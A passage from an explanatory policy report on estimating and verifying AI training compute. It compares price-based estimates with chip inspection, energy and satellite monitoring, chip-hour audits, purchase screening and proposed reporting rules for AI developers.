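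A better calculation starts with the number of chips. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. The two companies used them for trading, research, training and serving customers. Training V3 used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number, for less than two months. The run's 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 0.6% of what 50,000 chips provide in a year.

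For an owner, the formula for training compute therefore becomes

F = (K / c) × s × h × 3600 × P × u

where K is capital spending on chips and servers, c is the cost of each installed chip, s is the share of the chips used for the run and h is the run's length in hours. Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion on H100 servers at $23,750 per GPU, which buys about 42,000 GPUs. If half of them train one model for 30 days at 35% utilisation, the run uses about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of them train it for 180 days, it uses about 2.3 × 10^26. The estimate changes by a factor of 12 although the spending and the price of each chip are the same, and a company's accounts normally show neither s nor h.

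An outsider could instead estimate the hourly cost of an owned chip, but the answer depends on the accounting. Spreading the price of an H100 server over six years instead of four lowers the hourly cost from 68 cents to about 45. Andreessen Horowitz found that the rental prices of every GPU it tracked were between 9% and 143% higher than a steady decline over six years would predict. Asianet Newsable reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than in January. A company that bought A100s in 2020 and spread their price over six years would record no further cost by then, so dividing its recorded cost by a rental price would give zero compute even though the chips were still working.

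New York's original law and SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring owners to use the market price of cloud compute. A developer could apply that rule because it knew how many chip-hours it had used. An outsider who knows only the capital spending does not know the chip-hours and could not learn them from a better price index.

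## Proposals for verifying training compute, and what prices add to them

DeepSeek published its chip-hours, and an outsider could check them against the model's design. Verification researchers plan for a harder case, in which a developer or a government may lie about its training runs. Their schemes mostly count chips or operations and rarely use financial data.

### Inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips keep evidence of how they are used. At random times, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their hashes, ask for the matching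 transcripts, and re-run short stretches of training to check that each transcript is genuine. The re-runs would happen on computers that both sides trust, so the inspector would not see the raw data. A directory of chip owners, starting from the few factories that make advanced chips, would stop a developer from training on chips unknown to inspectors.

For a run that lasts a year, the number of chips to inspect that year is

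n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × r)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, r is the run's share of everything the owner's chips could compute in the year, and q is the chance that a chip used in the run still holds evidence. With a snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, q is about 95%. For a 90% chance of catching a run, an owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 760 inspections a year at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 75 at 10^26. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that it did. To catch smaller runs, the inspector can halve the threshold in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

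The number of inspections also grows with the number of chips in the world. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. For the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026, the formula gives about 115,000 inspections a year at 10^25 FLOP. At that growth rate, it would give about 380,000 a year later. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so 380,000 inspections would require 380 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

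Nobody yet has a proven way to detect a well-faked transcript. The firmware also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so the scheme would have to exempt some chips.

### Checks with and without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. A government can use five of them on its own: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and "financial intelligence". Under financial intelligence, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records. The paper bases this idea on the reporting of suspicious payments, which in the early 2010s helped US investigators uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. It also notes that buyers could avoid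 detection by using shell companies.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 35% utilisation, a 90-day run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 37,000 H100s and so about 37 megawatts, and satellites would probably detect a hidden site of that size. A 90-day run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of that, so they might miss the site.

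*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that a government acting alone can learn in broad terms what another is investing in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing unless both sides cooperate. In one of the report's designs, devices in a data centre's network record codes for the data that passes between chips. The operator later supplies the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked, where software confirms that the data matches the codes and follows the rules, without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to the report, nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but five years of serious work would make it possible.

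*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people, such as interviews with staff. In one layer, power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing a data centre has done, and the jobs its operator declares have to add up to that total. In a hypothetical case, the sensors suggest that 10,000 H100s worked for 90 days at 35% utilisation, or about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the declared jobs add up to only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator has to explain the remaining 9 × 10^24, which is almost enough for a training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

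Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's survey from 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think inspectors with enough physical access can often replace the missing technology.

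### Logs of chip-hours

The most developed proposal of 2026 comes from people who want AI companies to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any agreed slowdown short of switching the chips off depends on knowing how companies use their compute. Auditors would have to confirm the uses they can see and rule out hidden compute.

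*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for reporting how a company divides its compute. The company logs the chip-hours, chip type and dates of every job, converts the hours into one unit such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. It publishes each purpose's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra audit measures could hold the error to about 6%.

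That would be good enough to police a cap on the share of computing that goes to research, but it would work less well for a fixed threshold. If a company has a million H100 equivalents and the audit misses 6% of them, those 60,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is more than California's threshold.

Prices could distort the conversion into one unit. A company that weighted each chip by its rental price would undercount the work of newer chips such as the B200, which do more computing per dollar at SemiAnalysis's prices.

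| Proposal | What it counts | Who has to cooperate | Where money enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips and recorded training runs | Chipmakers, factories, chip owners, governments | Nowhere |
| Wasil and colleagues | Sites, energy, shipments, purchases, chips | Nobody in the suspected country, for half the methods | Bank reports of large purchases |
| Harack and colleagues | Computations in data centres | Both governments | Signs of large investment |
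| Baker and colleagues | Declared jobs, data traffic, power | Data-centre operators and their governments | Nowhere |
| Dean and Larsen | Chip-hours by purpose | AI companies and auditors | Not in the logs |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two, by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, included financial intelligence. Their comparison has no category for a price index.

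### Screening purchases

A bank sees the amount of a payment, so it needs chip prices to work out how many chips the payment bought. At Epoch AI's prices, the 14,700 GB300s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would cost between $560 million and $720 million. A tenth as many, enough for 10^25 FLOP in the same time, would cost $56 million to $72 million. A rule that flagged every hardware payment above $50 million would catch both orders at any price in these ranges.

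It would catch neither if the buyer split the order. Fifteen shell companies sharing the larger purchase would pay $37 million to $48 million each. The price is uncertain by a factor of 1.3, which matters much less than not knowing which buyers belong together. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, address that problem by listing checks on whether a customer is legitimate, where its chips are and what it uses them for. They think such checks could be in place in about a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a bill requiring one of them, location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

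A screen on hardware purchases would miss developers that rent their chips. Their bank would see only regular payments to a cloud company, which might cover ordinary business. To estimate compute from these payments, the bank would need the prices in long private contracts, which public indexes mostly omit. For purchases, the main missing prices are those of the newest chips, such as Vera Rubin.

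### Estimating a stock of chips

Prices help more with estimating how many chips a company or country owns, but often indirectly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown buyers. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1% of the chips in that last group if they were all H100s.

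Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the number of chips OpenAI uses, most of them rented, from the company's power capacity in each year. It converts megawatts into chips using the power each type needs and the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. This conversion doesn't use prices directly, but estimates of Nvidia's sales mix rest partly on dividing its revenue by assumed prices, so an error in those prices can affect the result.

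When nobody has reported a cluster's cost, Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying the number of chips by a public price and adding a margin for servers and networking. An outsider who divided such an estimate from a dataset by a chip price would only recover the number of chips Epoch AI started with.

Prices are a minor source of uncertainty in estimates of a whole country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's stock at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents by counting supply, and a separate estimate based on demand gave almost the same number. The article's author still trusts the figure only to within a factor of ten. The main doubts are about smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a better price index would not resolve either. Data on unit sales by chip type and customer would help most, but WSTS can't supply it without Nvidia's participation,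 and it does not collect customers' names.

Such estimates also go out of date quickly. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, an estimate that was correct six months ago is now too low by a factor of 1.8.

### Forecasting who will cross a threshold

A legislator who wants to know how many developers a threshold will cover in three years needs a price trend. Suppose that ten developers can afford a run at the threshold today, and that halving the cost of a run doubles the number who can afford it. If prices fall by 8.8% a year, the slowest of the trends compared earlier, 13 developers can afford the run after three years. The number is 33 at Epoch AI's rate of 33% a year, and 51 at the fastest rate, 42%. Only the slowest trend keeps the number near the ten or twenty models that Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold to cover.

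Forecasts still lack a long, quality-adjusted price index for AI chips, since Epoch AI's begins only in 2023. But budgets are growing too, and probably faster than prices are falling. If the world's capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending must be growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. This estimate is rough, because the capacity figure covers the total stock of chips and the price figure covers new sales. It still suggests that even a perfect price index would produce a wrong forecast if combined with a poor estimate of investment.

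### The case for leaving prices out

The laws now in force state their thresholds in operations. A developer knows how many chip-hours it used and can calculate the operations without looking up a price. If the EU's AI Office doubts a figure, it can demand the records and impose a fine. Refusing to provide them would count against the developer, as it does in a financial audit. Estimating operations from spending would add an uncertain price to a calculation that already depends on an uncertain utilisation rate.

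Better price data would not expose a company that lies carefully about its training compute. A regulator can estimate from spending roughly how much computing the company could have bought, but not which jobs it ran. New York has dropped its cost test, and treaty designers have left price indexes out of their plans. On this view, money for a new index would be better spent on auditors.

This seems right for a regulator dealing with a company in its own jurisdiction. But most others who want to check a claim, such as journalists, university researchers and foreign governments, can't demand chip-hours, and developers don't volunteer much. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that few of their developers say what hardware they used.

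A company can also give a regulator a false log, and an outside estimate may be the only reason to suspect it. Spending provides a rough estimate. Suppose a company's reported budget implies 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the outsider knows the exact price, uncertainty about utilisation and the budget leaves a range from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would have reason to question a declaration of 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, because it is below this range. But a declaration of 2 × 10^25 would be consistent with the estimate even if the true figure were twice as high.

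The price check catches large understatements of training compute by companies whose budgets are public. A secret data centre has no public budget to start from, so power data and satellite images are more useful there.

### Confidential reports, delays and bands

A law could require chip sellers and cloud companies to report prices to a statistical office, whereas the industry's data pools relied on volunteers. Companies could not withdraw, and the office would see real contract prices. The companies would bear the risk of a leak, which could show one cloud company what its rival pays Nvidia.

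Publishing the results would be harder. Any index of AI chips would mostly follow Nvidia's prices, so the disclosure rules that probably ended the US microprocessor index would also apply. Collecting the prices from buyers, as the old wafer survey did, would hide what each buyer paid, but the average for an Nvidia chip would still reveal Nvidia's price.

Publishing prices after a delay makes them less useful to competitors. The delay causes little error when an outsider is checking a finished run, because the older price is the right one, but it causes more for a run under way. Someone who used the October 2025 price of a one-year H100 contract for a deal signed in March 2026 would overestimate the compute by 38%.

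Price bands look like a better compromise. If the office said only that the average H100 contract cost between $2 and $3 an hour, the outsider's estimate would span a factor of 3.9, compared with 3.7 with the exact price. Both figures use the earlier rule for combining errors and the same uncertainty about utilisation and the budget. A competitor could not detect a 10% discount that kept the average within the band. Bands protect least when the average crosses a boundary, because a move into the next band shows that it has just passed $3.

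A regulator could also build its own price index. Unlike a commercial publisher, it could demand to see contracts, and a single official figure would have settled most arguments over California's and New York's cost tests. Those tests are gone, so the index's main users would be outsiders and traders. The regulator would have to resolve the quality-adjustment questions that divided economists over Intel's chips, and if futures contracts were tied to the index, companies would have a financial reason to distort the prices they reported.

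### Reporting chip-hours directly

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting computing data from companies in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would have required companies to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on fast-networked clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, including their plans for the next six months.

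A cluster of that size is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s by 16-bit speed. Neither test uses a price, but at $25,000 each those chips would cost roughly $2.5 billion. At 35% utilisation, the cluster performs 10^26 operations in 33 days. A cluster half as big would fall below the second test's threshold, but it would meet the first test if it trained one model for 90 days.

According to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, the proposal relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule.

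Most of the loss of secrecy would have come from reporting those six-month plans, which a rival or a foreign intelligence service would value far more than last year's chip prices. Outsiders would have gained little directly, because the reports were for the government.

Publishing each model's training compute would help outsiders more than any price series, and it need not reveal much. Training compute is about six operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3's compute would be the same with twice the active parameters and half the tokens. A rival could therefore work out the model's size only if the developer also published the token count. A regulator could reveal still less by publishing a range, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 operations".

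The kind of disclosure Dean and Larsen propose would reveal more of a company's strategy. In their example, 64% of computing goes to research on more capable models and 19% to serving customers. They also want companies to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside that research, so readers can judge whether the company labeled its projects honestly. They would first put the figures in the safety frameworks California already requires, and later move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports.

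None of these duties would apply to a foreign developer that owns its chips. For foreign developers that rent chips from American companies, ChinaTalk proposes that cloud providers identify their customers to the US government, as banks do. The government would then know who rents the chips, but the cloud companies would have to hand over their customer lists, and foreign customers with something to hide could move to a provider outside the US.
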